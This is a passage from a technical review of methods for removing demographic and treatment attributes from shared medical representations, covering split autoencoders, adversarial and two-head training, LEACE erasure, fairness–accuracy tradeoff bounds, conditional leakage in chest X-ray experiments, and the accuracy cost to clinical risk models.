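⟨A_z, A_b⟩ / √( ⟨A_z, A_z⟩ ⟨A_b, A_b⟩ )

where ⟨A_z, A_b⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The result is high when patients who are close together in b are also close together in z. This quantity, a form of distance correlation, can detect nonlinear dependence, and it is about 0.45 for the invented latent. Unlike the first penalty, it pools sick and healthy patients. Training treats b as fixed in both penalties, so they can change z but cannot make b a worse record of the attribute.

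Another term pulls together the representations of patients from different demographic groups who have the same disease and similar X-ray patterns.

Sun and colleagues tested four diagnostic tasks on 34,809 CheXpert images, with eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. The table gives averages over the four tasks. The equalized-odds gap measures how much true and false positive rates differ between the groups. The last three rows give the accuracies of nonlinear probes on z.

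| Measure (percent) | Ordinary training | Adversary | Two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic AUC | 83.80 | 81.83 | 83.36 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 15.41 | 15.73 | 10.86 |
| Age, from z | 72.32 | 70.94 | 69.43 |
| Sex, from z | 86.22 | 85.95 | 82.50 |
| Ethnicity, from z | 62.00 | 61.94 | 59.35 |

The two-head model spread its errors more evenly with almost no loss of AUC, but it did not hide the attributes. If the two sexes were equally common, so that guessing was right half the time, the probe would have kept nine tenths of its advantage over guessing. The drop for sex, 3.7 percentage points, is also only about the size of the standard deviation of the two-head result across the four tasks. As with the split autoencoder, the penalties make z independent of b, so information about sex that b misses can stay in z.

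Sun and colleagues also propose a new measure of removal that compares the overall geometry of z with that of a representation trained only on demographics. By this measure, the similarity fell by 59 percent, a far better result than the probes gave. One likely reason is that overall geometry depends mostly on the directions in which patients differ most, while a probe can magnify a small difference. The probe better indicates what a recipient could learn.

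Using two separate heads without the penalties or the alignment term gave an equalized-odds gap of 16.67 percent and an AUC of 82.21, both worse than ordinary training. Adding only the alignment term widened the gap to 17.72 percent, while adding only the two penalties narrowed it to 14.28 percent.

### Linear erasure after training

All the methods so far change how the encoder learns, so they don't help a hospital that uses an encoder trained by someone else. Linear erasure changes the finished representation instead. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known formula, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates it for hospitals that share representations of medical images.

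Write r for the finished representation, μ for its average over patients, and Σ for its covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Let c be the list of covariances between each number in r and the attribute. For a yes-or-no attribute, c points along the difference between the two groups' averages. The edited representation is

r′ = r − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (r − μ)

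Working from right to left, the formula first subtracts the average from r and multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the numbers uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The matrix P then picks out the component along Σ^(−1/2) c, the only direction in which the group averages now differ. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) converts that component back to the original units, and the formula subtracts it from r. If Σ has no inverse because some numbers are redundant, the formula uses a pseudoinverse instead.

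With one yes-or-no attribute, this simplifies to

r′ = r − s c, where s = cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ) / (cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c)

The score s is a rescaled best linear prediction of the attribute from r. LEACE moves each patient parallel to the line between the group averages, and moves them further the more strongly a linear model would classify them. The covariance of s with the attribute is 1, so the covariance of r′ with the attribute is c − c = 0, and the two groups have the same average r′.

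Suppose r has two numbers with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and men average one unit more than women on the first and the same on the second. LEACE leaves the second number unchanged and replaces the first with its linear prediction from the second, a mean squared change of 0.75. Setting the first number to its average would also equalise the groups' averages, but with a mean squared change of 1. LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change of any linear edit that equalises the averages.

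Once the edit has made the average representation the same for men and women, no linear model can predict sex from the representations better than the best constant guess under any convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy. A linear model gives each patient a score, and after the edit the average score is the same number, m, for both groups. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score, so a model that gives every patient the score m does at least as well.

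He and colleagues stress two limits of the guarantee. First, it holds exactly for the patients used to fit μ, Σ and c, but only approximately for anyone else. A logistic regression trained on those same patients will output a constant and score an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so that result is no evidence about new patients. Second, the guarantee covers only linear models. For the invented latent, c is zero, so LEACE changes nothing.

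On X-rays, the second limit seems to matter a lot. After LEACE, Parikh and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.836 to 0.838 for edema and 0.962 to 0.963 for sex, slightly higher than the 0.961 for sex without erasure. Combining LEACE with random nonlinear features brought linear probes close to chance, but nonlinear probes still reached 0.831 to 0.905. Obliviator, which also edits finished representations but targets nonlinear dependence, reduced the AUC for sex to 0.500 to 0.514, but also reduced the AUC for edema to 0.749 to 0.759.

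LEACE needs attribute labels to fit the formula but not to apply it. *Oracle LEACE*, a post from the AI research group EleutherAI, describes a variant that uses each patient's true attribute during the edit, which permits a smaller change to the representation. The post warns that this variant can increase the information available to nonlinear models. For instance, suppose a latent takes only whole numbers and men average half a unit more than women. Subtracting half a unit from every man's value equalises the averages but leaves men with fractions and women with whole numbers.

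Because the edit takes little compute and is separate from training, researchers also use it in experiments. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* applies LEACE to chest X-ray representations to test whether removing demographic information makes it harder to tell whose images were in the training data. He et al. use LEACE to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube. Such experiments need a control because removing any direction from a representation can lower accuracy. As a control, *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) shuffles the sex and age labels among patients 100 times, repeats the erasure each time, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss under the true labels.

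A hospital could also apply LEACE to the z of a split autoencoder, which would block linear probes even if the split had failed. If the latents are hourly, it should fit a separate formula for each hour, because one formula fitted to all hours at once could leave differences between the group averages in particular hours. For stays of equal length, making the group averages equal in every hour also blocks a linear model that reads all the hours together.

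### The methods compared

The AUCs in the last column are for edema and sex on CheXpert, where ordinary training gave 0.840 and 0.961 in the exploratory comparison.

| Method | When it needs the attribute label | Separate part for the attribute | Guarantee | What leaked in medical tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split autoencoder (Flexibly Fair VAE, STEER) | Training | Yes | z is free of the attribute if b captures all of it and z is independent of b; a trained model meets neither condition exactly | Unknown for STEER, whose main article has no probe on z |
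| Matching distributions (Variational Fair Autoencoder) | Training and use | No | The penalty is zero only if the groups match, given unlimited data | Age, to a random forest, in Louizos and colleagues' health data |
| Adversary | Training | Not in the basic form | None against models stronger than the adversary | Sex, at an AUC of 0.950, with edema at 0.842 |
| Two heads | Training | Yes | None | Sex, at 82.5 percent accuracy against 86.2 before, in the tests by Sun and colleagues |
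| LEACE | Fitting the formula | No | No linear model beats a constant guess on the patients used for fitting | Sex, at an AUC of 0.962 to 0.963, with edema at 0.836 to 0.838 |

If a hospital's partners need only one forecast, it can more simply share the risk score instead of the representation. Parikh and colleagues built a score for edema without using the patient's sex. Its AUC was 0.825 to 0.829 for predicting edema and 0.510 to 0.512 for predicting sex, and it still met their standard when the probes received repeated releases of the score. But partners can't use such a score to predict other outcomes, and predicting them is the main reason to share a representation.

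## When the attribute and the outcome are related

The risk score for edema contained almost no information about a patient's sex. A risk score for death in intensive care would contain more information about a patient's age, because older patients die more often. No training method can prevent this if the score is accurate and works equally well at every age. A hospital can still require a representation that is independent of age, but this makes predictions less accurate, by an amount that depends on how closely age and death are related.

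Let a be 1 for older patients and 0 for younger ones, and let y be 1 for patients who die. The shares of older and younger patients who die are π₁ and π₀, and their difference, β = π₁ − π₀, measures how closely the attribute and the outcome are related.

Suppose that 14 percent of older patients and 4 percent of younger patients die, so β, the difference in death rates, is 0.10. In both age groups, a model marks as high-risk 80 percent of the patients who die and 20 percent of those who survive. It then marks 28.4 percent of older patients (0.14 × 80 + 0.86 × 20) but only 22.4 percent of younger ones, so the mark is weak evidence that a patient is older. The gap of 6 percentage points is β times 60, the difference between the marking rates for patients who die and those who survive. The gap disappears only if β is zero or if those two marking rates are equal, in which case the mark could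 not help predict death.

The same argument holds for any score s computed from a representation. If s reveals nothing about age among patients with the same outcome, its distribution in each age group is a mixture of one distribution for survivors and one for deaths:

p(s | a) = (1 − π_a) p(s | y = 0) + π_a p(s | y = 1)

Subtracting the younger group from the older one gives

p(s | a = 1) − p(s | a = 0) = β [ p(s | y = 1) − p(s | y = 0) ]

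If s is also independent of age, the left side is zero, so the bracket must be zero when β is not. Patients who die and patients who survive then have the same scores, and s cannot predict death. Fairness researchers call the two requirements independence and separation, and He and colleagues apply the result to shared representations.

A useful representation can therefore be independent of age, but only if it reveals age among patients with the same outcome. For example, one could replace each patient's risk with its percentile within the patient's age group. The percentiles are spread evenly in both groups, so they reveal nothing about age, and they still rank patients in the same group correctly. But more of the patients with high percentiles die in the older group than in the younger group, so older survivors have lower percentiles on average than younger survivors. A ward that ranked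 all its patients by percentile would also place some younger patients above older ones at higher risk.

*FADES* (Jang and Wang, 2024) describes the same conflict in split autoencoders. If z predicts the outcome y well and b predicts the attribute a well, their predictions will be about as strongly related as y and a are, so z and b cannot be independent. Jang and Wang expect this conflict to make training unstable and worsen the tradeoff between fairness and accuracy.

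### A lower bound on the error

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how many errors independence must cause. Let err₁ and err₀ be the shares of older and younger patients for whom a yes-or-no prediction is wrong. If the prediction is independent of a, then

err₀ + err₁ ≥ |π₁ − π₀|

If a model's predictions of death are independent of age group, it predicts death for the same share of patients, m, in both groups. If a share π₁ of older patients die, the model must be wrong for at least a share |π₁ − m| of them. Likewise, if a share π₀ of younger patients die, it must be wrong for at least a share |π₀ − m| of them. By the triangle inequality, the two error rates add up to at least |π₁ − π₀|.

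At least one group must therefore have an error rate of |β|/2 or more. The bound holds for every encoder and predictor, with any amount of data. It counts both groups equally, whereas the overall error rate can stay low even when a small minority has most of the errors. If the prediction is only roughly independent of a, the bound falls by the demographic parity distance.

Zhao and Gordon tested the effect on the Adult census records, in which 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women earn at least $50,000 a year, a difference (β) of 0.197. They trained a network to predict income, with an adversary that tried to infer sex from its last hidden layer. Without the adversary, the error rates for men and women summed to 0.275 and the parity distance was 0.189. With an adversary weight of 5, the distance fell to 0.032 and the sum of the errors rose to 0.295. With a weight of 50, the distance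 was 0.028 and the sum was 0.360.

The errors rose as the theory predicts, but the bound does not account for the size of the increase. At the highest weight, it requires the errors to sum to at least 0.169, less than half the observed sum. Most of the added error came from the last increase in weight, which hardly changed the parity distance, so this added error probably reflects excessive adversarial training more than the theoretical limit.

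The bound is weaker still for deaths in hospital. Suppose that 9.2 percent of patients die and that the two age groups are equally large. The difference in death rates between the groups, β, is greatest when every death occurs among older patients. Then 18.4 percent of them die, so β cannot exceed 0.184. A model that predicts survival for everyone has error rates that sum to 0.184 across the two groups, so the bound never exceeds the error of this useless model. When β is 0.05, the bound is far below that error. To learn how much independence worsens a mortality model, a hospital needs a result about how well the model ranks patients.

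### What the outcome itself reveals

A hospital has to decide which leaks to prevent before it measures the drawbacks of preventing them. He et al. distinguish two ways a recipient can learn the attribute a. Imputation uses only the relation between a and the outcome y. For example, someone who knows that a patient died can guess that the patient was older without seeing the representation. Conditional leakage is what the representation reveals about a beyond what y reveals. It exists whenever a and the representation are related among patients with the same outcome.

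The best AUC for predicting a from y alone is

1/2 + |β|/2

Suppose an attacker must guess which of two patients is older, where one is drawn at random from the older group and one from the younger. The attacker knows only whether each patient died. If only one died, the attacker picks that one, and otherwise tosses a coin. The chance that only the older patient died exceeds the chance that only the younger one did by β, so the guess is right with probability 1/2 + β/2. He et al. call this value the imputation ceiling. It is 0.525 when β is 0.05 and 0.59 when β is 0.18. A representation without conditional leakage cannot give an attacker a higher AUC than this.

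Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call the same quantity fundamental leakage, because nobody can share an accurate prediction of y without this leakage. For example, in a set of labelled face photographs, "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of −0.31, so even a service that only rates attractiveness gives away some information about sex.

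Stadler and colleagues also proved that a useful representation must reveal something beyond y when y is never certain from the record, as is surely true of most forecasts of death. Every useful representation reveals more about some attribute than y does, by at least as much as the representation's usefulness for y. The attribute may be an artificial one that nobody cares about, so the theorem does not imply that a mortality model must reveal race. It does imply that a useful z built to predict death will also contain other information.

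Their experiments suggest that ordinary attributes are affected too. They used 13,143 face photographs with 12 yes-or-no labels, using each label in turn as the task and as the sensitive attribute. For every task, an attacker who already knew the correct task label gained more about at least one other label than the model gained on its own task. Retraining each model to hide the attribute that leaked most reduced that leak, but an attacker could always find another attribute that still leaked as badly, and hiding one attribute made others easier to predict. A hospital that removes race from z should therefore test whether z now reveals more about other attributes, such as a psychiatric diagnosis.

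### Why tests on the whole population miss conditional leakage

A hospital might test an edited representation by checking that an attacker's AUC does not exceed the imputation ceiling. An AUC above the ceiling proves conditional leakage, but an AUC below it does not rule it out. The attacker's AUC averages over pairs of patients, one with the attribute and one without, and only pairs with the same outcome measure conditional leakage. He and colleagues show that these make up at most 1 − |β| of all pairs, so if β is 0.77, at least 77 percent of pairs have different outcomes. Erasure can ruin the attacker's ranking of the pairs with different outcomes, which lowers the AUC for the whole population, and leave the ranking within each outcome group largely intact.

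Even when β is zero, a representation that reveals nothing about a by itself can reveal a exactly when combined with y. Suppose a and y are independent fair coin flips, and the representation is a single number that is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The number is 1 for half the patients in each group, so it is independent of a, but anyone who also knows y can work out a. Recipients often know y, because hospitals send outcomes along with representations so that others can train models on them.

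Linear erasure, which makes the average representation equal in both groups, leaves conditional leakage behind whenever β is not zero and the edited representation still predicts y linearly. The reason lies in how the covariance between a representation r and the attribute divides into parts:

Cov(r, a) = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of patients who die. For survivors and patients who die, respectively, the covariances between r and a are c₀ and c₁, the average representations are μ₀ and μ₁, and the shares of older patients are ρ₀ and ρ₁. Linear erasure makes the left side zero. If the two groups still differ in both their average representation and their share of older patients, the last term on the right is not zero. The first two terms must cancel it, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero. A linear model can then predict age from r in at least one of the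 two groups.

Step 8 of the hospital's protocol is designed to catch this by repeating the leakage test separately among patients who died and patients who survived. He and colleagues combine the results into a conditional AUC, which is the average of the outcome groups' AUCs, weighted by the number of pairs in each group. They also advise looking at the separate AUCs, because the average can hide a group in which the attacker does well.

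### The cost to a linear predictor

The same condition, equal averages in both groups, also determines what a linear predictor loses. Let s be a linear score for death. Among patients of age group a, let m_a be the average score of survivors and d_a the amount by which the average score of those who die exceeds it. The average for the whole group is then m_a + π_a d_a. Making these averages equal for older and younger patients gives

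m₁ − m₀ = π₀ d₀ − π₁ d₁

If the score separates deaths from survivors equally well in both groups, so that d₀ = d₁ = d, the right side is −βd. Older survivors must then score βd lower than younger survivors to offset the higher death rate among older patients, and older patients who die must score lower than younger patients who die by the same amount. This shift changes comparisons across age groups but not within them.

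He and colleagues turn this shift into AUCs. If scores follow bell curves with the same variance in all four combinations of age and outcome, the AUC within each age group is Φ(u), with Φ as before and u equal to d divided by √2 times the standard deviation. Across the groups, the AUCs are

- Φ((1 − β)u) for older patients who die against younger survivors
- Φ((1 + β)u) for younger patients who die against older survivors

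An AUC of 0.85 within groups corresponds to u = 1.036, which gives these results:

| Difference in outcome rates (β) | Older deaths against younger survivors | Younger deaths against older survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

At 0.77, the model can hardly distinguish an older patient who dies from a younger one who survives. It is excellent at ranking pairs in which the younger patient dies and the older one survives, but this helps little because such pairs are rare when age and death are strongly related.

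With 9.2 percent mortality and two groups of equal size, β cannot be 0.77, and the loss in AUC is modest. If 11.7 percent of older patients and 6.7 percent of younger ones die, the overall AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.848. If all the deaths are among older patients, it falls to about 0.82. These figures assume that the original score has an AUC of 0.85 for pairs of deaths and survivors from any combination of age groups. A model that can use age would probably rank older patients who die above younger survivors more reliably than that, so its AUC could fall further.

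The formula assumes that the attribute and the outcome each have two values, the predictor is linear, the scores are normally distributed with equal variances, and the group averages are exactly equal. The short version also assumes that the score separates the outcomes equally well in both groups, but He and colleagues give a longer version that does not. To estimate the loss in performance before erasing anything, a hospital must also assume that erasure does not change the AUC within each group.

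The formula is also relevant to split autoencoders, because if z is fully independent of a, its group averages are equal too. In that case, though, the bell curves can only be an approximation, since mixing the same two curves in different proportions never gives identical distributions.

He and colleagues tested the formula on CelebA, with 85 pairs of labels and four pretrained image models. They compared the predicted and observed losses in AUC from pairs of photographs in different groups. The formula was off by 0.002 to 0.003 on average, and estimates made only from the representations before erasure were almost as accurate. In the third of label pairs with the strongest relation, where the average size of β was 0.23, the loss from photographs in different groups was 0.031 to 0.039 for linear predictors and at most 0.003 for small neural networks. Linear erasure thus makes part of the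 outcome information unavailable to linear predictors but not to nonlinear ones.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues then tested the theory on medical images in which the attribute and the outcome were very strongly related. The outcome was a diagnosis of pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often drain the air through a chest tube, and the presence of a tube was the sensitive attribute because it reveals a patient's past treatment.

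Experts marked chest tubes and pneumothoraces on 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 (88 percent) also showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of the images without a tube. β is therefore about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling is 0.886.

The main experiment used representations from RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays. The researchers fitted the erasure formula on some patients, trained attackers on others and tested on a third set. They compared LEACE, which removes a single direction, with their own version, which works within diagnosis groups and removes two. One is the difference that a tube makes to the average representation among patients with a pneumothorax, and the other is the same difference among patients without one. The new version keeps the part of the tube signal that follows from the diagnosis.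 Fitting it requires tube and diagnosis labels for each patient, but applying it does not.

| AUC | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within diagnosis groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

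LEACE cut the linear predictor's AUC by 0.176, and 73 percent of the loss came from pairs of one image with a tube and one without. Before erasure, the predictor detected treated pneumothoraces more easily than untreated ones, presumably because it used the tube as a clue. After erasure, it detected them much less easily than untreated ones. The formula predicted a loss of about 0.15 from such pairs, but the observed loss was 0.128. The estimate was too high because LEACE had equalised the averages only approximately for new patients. When He and colleagues put the remaining difference into the formula, the error fell to 0.002.

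On the whole population, an attacker who saw only the edited representations predicted the tube with an AUC of 0.804, well below the ceiling of 0.886, so a hospital would have concluded that the representations revealed no more than the diagnosis did. Within diagnosis groups, however, the AUC was 0.771, with a 95 percent interval of 0.744 to 0.797. Most of this leak was nonlinear, since a logistic regression reached only 0.606.

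Erasure within diagnosis groups recovered about three quarters of the lost linear accuracy, with almost the same conditional leakage as LEACE. A test on the whole population would have ranked the two methods wrongly, because the AUC for predicting the tube rose from 0.804 to 0.857. Most of that increase comes from information already available from the diagnosis.

Neither method offers much privacy, as a neural network can still identify many of the patients who had a tube. He and colleagues also tried a method proposed for medical images that subtracts the average difference between patients with and without the attribute. This method made the attribute easier to detect, raising a neural network's conditional AUC by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unedited representations.

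The medical evidence comes from a single pair of labels, tube and pneumothorax. Each test fold had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, so the estimate of the direction to erase in that group was poor. On CelebA, erasure within outcome groups removed about two thirds of the cross-group loss for the most strongly related labels. It was slightly worse than LEACE for the most weakly related labels, and the overall improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The case for erasing within outcome groups is therefore strong when a hospital wants to hide a treatment that closely follows the diagnosis, and weaker for a pair such as sex and death.

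### Autoencoders with a third subspace

Erasure within outcome groups allows z to reveal whatever y reveals about b. Some split autoencoders also keep the information that the attribute and the outcome share, but in a separate block of latents, w. This is meant to let z be independent of b, since z no longer has to carry the shared information.

*Learning Disentangled Representation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification via Fairness-aware Information Alignment* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early method that splits the representation into three blocks, z, b and w. Two classifiers train z to predict the outcome and b to predict the attribute, while two adversaries remove information about the attribute from z and about the outcome from b. Information related to both can't stay in either block, but the decoder needs it to rebuild the image, so it goes into w. As in the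 Flexibly Fair VAE, a total correlation penalty keeps the blocks independent of one another.

Park and colleagues trained classifiers on each block to test what information it contained. They used CelebA, with attractiveness as the outcome and sex as the attribute.

| Model and block | Accuracy for attractiveness (percent) | Accuracy for sex (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibly Fair VAE, z | 62.2 | 69.1 |
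| Flexibly Fair VAE, b | 67.4 | 76.7 |
| Three blocks, z | 60.3 | 63.0 |
| Three blocks, b | 56.6 | 67.3 |
| Three blocks, w | 67.2 | 68.9 |

In the Flexibly Fair VAE, the block that users discard (b) predicted the outcome better than the block they keep (z). When the attribute and the outcome are related, discarding b loses clinical information. With a third, shared block (w), b contained much less information about the outcome, and z contained less about sex. But w predicted sex better than either of the other blocks.

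Park and colleagues passed w through one more layer and added the result to z. They trained the layer to help predict the outcome and to defeat an adversary that predicts the attribute. Their method's gap in true positive rate between men and women was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 15.0 for the Flexibly Fair VAE, and its accuracy averaged over the groups was 63.5 percent, compared with 59.2. The extra layer still has the original problem on a smaller scale, because it has to keep what w reveals about the outcome and remove what w reveals about the attribute.

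Jang and Wang's FADES keeps w intact and predicts the outcome from z and w, and the attribute from b and w. It penalises the conditional mutual information between the two predictions, which measures how much one reveals about the other once w is known. The predictions therefore only need to be independent given w. The penalty would also be zero if w contained all the information about both labels, so FADES adds a term that rewards uncertain predictions from w alone.

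Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CAD-VAE*, refined this design. Their model has four blocks: z, b, w and one for features unrelated to either label, such as the background of a photograph. Training combines the autoencoder objective and the total correlation penalty with three further parts:

- One classifier predicts the outcome from z and w, and another predicts the attribute from b and w.
- Two opposing classifiers try to predict the attribute from z alone and the outcome from b alone, while the encoder learns to make their predictions as uncertain as possible.
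- A term for w favours predictions that are uncertain when the model averages z over all the images in a batch, but confident when it averages z only over images with the same outcome. A matching term does the same for the attribute and b. Together they are meant to limit w to the overlap.

The second part of Ma and colleagues' design minimises a simpler quantity that is never larger than the conditional mutual information, although they describe it as minimising the conditional mutual information directly. Reducing this lower bound does not necessarily reduce the conditional mutual information itself, so the training objective does not guarantee the independence that the design requires.

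The model still outperformed FADES and the Flexibly Fair VAE at predicting smiles on CelebA with sex as the attribute. Its accuracy was 0.939 and its demographic parity distance was 0.065, compared with 0.918 and 0.135 for FADES and 0.892 and 0.072 for the Flexibly Fair VAE. An earlier version of the paper, *CAD-VAE* (2025), gave the model 0.923 and 0.112 on the same test, with identical figures for all the competing models, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The model was also ahead on coloured digits, where the researchers made colour match the digit in 95 percent of the training images. It classified 86.7 percent correctly, compared with 78.2 percent for FADES and 74.4 percent for the Flexibly Fair VAE.

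These models predict from z and w, which together are not independent of the attribute. The researchers have moved the related information into a labelled part of the representation, but the predictor still uses it. When Ma and colleagues replaced b and w in a photograph with those of another person, the model added make-up to women's faces and moustaches to men's, so w evidently contains features typical of one sex.

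The third subspace, w, may also keep more information about the attribute a than prediction requires. He and colleagues ask whether a representation reveals more about a than y does. Models with a third subspace only require z and b to be independent given w, and w may reveal far more about a than y does. In an intensive-care model, w might hold signs of frailty, which help to predict death and also indicate age. It might also hold a difference in how staff treat older patients. Training cannot distinguish the two, because both are related to age and to death.

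Dividing the latents into three blocks at least lets a hospital choose which to share. It can share z alone, which hides the attribute better but predicts the outcome less accurately, or share both z and w and accept that they reveal more about the attribute. The papers that introduced these three models tested them on faces, pets and digits, not on patients.

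## What removal costs in clinical prediction

A hospital that shares only the learned representation z will usually predict outcomes less accurately than it could from the full record. Hiding the attribute accounts for only part of that loss. Compressing a record into a few dozen latents loses information even when nothing is hidden, and training those latents on one outcome changes how well they predict others. When the attribute and the outcome are only weakly related, these two effects can be larger than the theoretical loss from removing the attribute.

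### Three parts of the cost

Comparing four models separates the parts, if all four use the same patients and the same kind of predictor. Each row differs from the row above in one way.

| Model | Change from the row above | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|
| A network trained directly on the record | None | Reference |
| An autoencoder trained only to rebuild the record, with a predictor on its latents | The record passes through the latents | Compression |
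| The same autoencoder, trained to predict the outcome as well | Clinical loss added | Supervision |
| The same autoencoder, with the terms that hide the attribute | α and γ above zero | Removal |

Supervision usually reduces the loss in accuracy from removal for the outcome used in training, but can increase it for every other outcome. Suppose the four models predict death with AUCs of 0.88, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.85. Removal lowers the AUC by 0.01, the difference between the third and fourth models. Comparing only the first and last models would put the loss at 0.03, and comparing the last with the unsupervised autoencoder, at 0.82, would suggest that removal improved prediction. The published loss for STEER comes from comparing only the first and last models.

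### Compression

The clearest measurement of compression comes from electrocardiograms (ECGs). In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) trained variational autoencoders on about 1.17 million ECGs from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied MIMIC-IV. They wanted to know how much less accurate an explainable model is, so they removed no attribute and used no clinical labels to train the autoencoders. Each input was the median of the heartbeats in one recording.

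They set the average divergence from the prior to 25, 50, 100 or 200 nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so the latents could hold at most about 36 bits of information about an ECG at the lowest setting and 289 at the highest. They then trained a linear model and a small neural network on the latents to predict sex, age and death within five years.

| Divergence (nats) | Latents in use | Sex, AUC: linear | Sex, AUC: network | Death, AUC: linear | Death, AUC: network | Age, error in years: linear | Age, error in years: network |
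|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 10.85 | 9.71 |
| 50 | 23 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 10.49 | 9.29 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 10.17 | 8.93 |
| 200 | 51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 10.07 | 8.52 |

Cutting the information to an eighth lowered the network's AUC for predicting death by only 0.02, while replacing the network with a linear model lowered it by 0.04 at every latent size. The kind of predictor therefore affected AUC more than the size of the latent space did, and changing both at once in a study makes it impossible to isolate the effect of compression.

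Compression did not hide the patients' sex either, since even the smallest model had plenty of room for one more bit.

To measure the total performance loss from compression, Patlatzoglou and colleagues trained a deep network directly on the same heartbeats. It reached an AUC of 0.84 for death and 0.93 for sex. The small network reached 0.81 and 0.91 on the latents of their best autoencoder, which had 80 latents in use and extra training on 2.2 million Brazilian ECGs. A deep network trained on that autoencoder's reconstructed heartbeats also reached 0.81 for death, so the loss probably occurred in the autoencoder rather than the predictor. Although the study removed no sensitive attributes, a linear model on the same latents reached only 0.76 for death, 0.08 below the direct network.

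Using the median beat instead of the full ten-second recording lowered predictive performance about as much as the autoencoder did. A deep network given the full recording predicted death with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.84 from the median beat, which no longer shows the heart's rhythm.

Patlatzoglou and colleagues also found that the latents holding the most information about the ECG did not always help with prediction. Training the latents on the outcome can correct this, and a larger weight on the clinical loss generally improved STEER's SOFA forecasts.

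### Removal in a model of hospital deaths

Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, studied 129,633 adults admitted to Stanford's hospital. They used about 368,000 yes-or-no features, recorded by the end of the admission day, to predict death in hospital (2.3 percent of patients) and stays of seven days or more (20.1 percent).

Their autoencoder resembles the Variational Fair Autoencoder and is also trained on the outcome, with an MMD penalty on differences between the groups' latents. A separate predictor forecasts the outcome from the 128 latents and the attribute together, so the method does not remove the attribute from the predictor's input. It aims to keep the forecast the same if a patient's race, sex or age group changes.

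To enforce this, the autoencoder simulates each patient's outcome with a different value of the attribute. When the simulated outcome matches the real one, a pairing penalty applies to the squared difference between the predictor's two forecasts, measured before it converts them to probabilities. The table shows AUCs for the whole test set.

| Outcome and attribute | Direct network | Autoencoder, no pairing penalty | Pairing penalty of weight 1 | Pairing penalty of weight 10 |
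|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, race | 0.893 | 0.859 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Death, sex | 0.893 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.760 |
| Death, age | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.822 | 0.810 |
| Long stay, race | 0.851 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.843 |
| Long stay, sex | 0.851 | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.835 |
| Long stay, age | 0.851 | 0.822 | 0.836 | 0.835 |

For predicting long stays, nearly all the loss in performance came from the autoencoder, and the pairing penalty added little or nothing. For predicting deaths, the autoencoder lowered performance by 0.014 to 0.034, and the penalty could lower it by much more.

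The models in the column without the pairing penalty were still trained with the MMD penalty. Pfohl and colleagues did not train a version without the MMD penalty, so it is unclear how much of the loss in predictive performance came from compressing the record and how much from matching the groups. For each weight, they also chose the model whose paired forecasts differed least on the validation patients, even if another model predicted better, which probably makes the loss look larger than it had to be.

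The attributes are too weakly related to death to explain these losses. Death rates were 2.0 percent for Black and 2.1 percent for White patients, and ranged from 0.7 percent in the youngest age group to 3.6 percent in the oldest. By the formula of He and colleagues, a difference of 5 percentage points lowers an AUC of 0.85 by only about 0.002. Most of the loss must come from the method or from having few deaths to train on.

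The predicted probabilities worsened more than the ranking. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for death and 0 for survival. The direct network scored 0.0206. Giving every patient the average risk of 2.3 percent would score about 0.0225, and the models built to be fair on race did worse than that, scoring 0.0254 without the pairing penalty and 0.0228 at weight 1. They still ranked patients far better than chance, so their probabilities must have been badly calibrated, meaning the predicted risks did not match how often patients died. A hospital would have to check the probabilities to notice this, and could then correct much of it by refitting them.

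Mortality AUC fell for every racial group. At weight 1, it dropped from 0.869 to 0.764 for White patients, from 0.913 to 0.818 for Hispanic patients and from 0.899 to 0.870 for Black patients. The smaller loss for Black patients means little, because at the cohort's death rate the test set would include only about ten deaths in that group.

### Fairness penalties without an autoencoder

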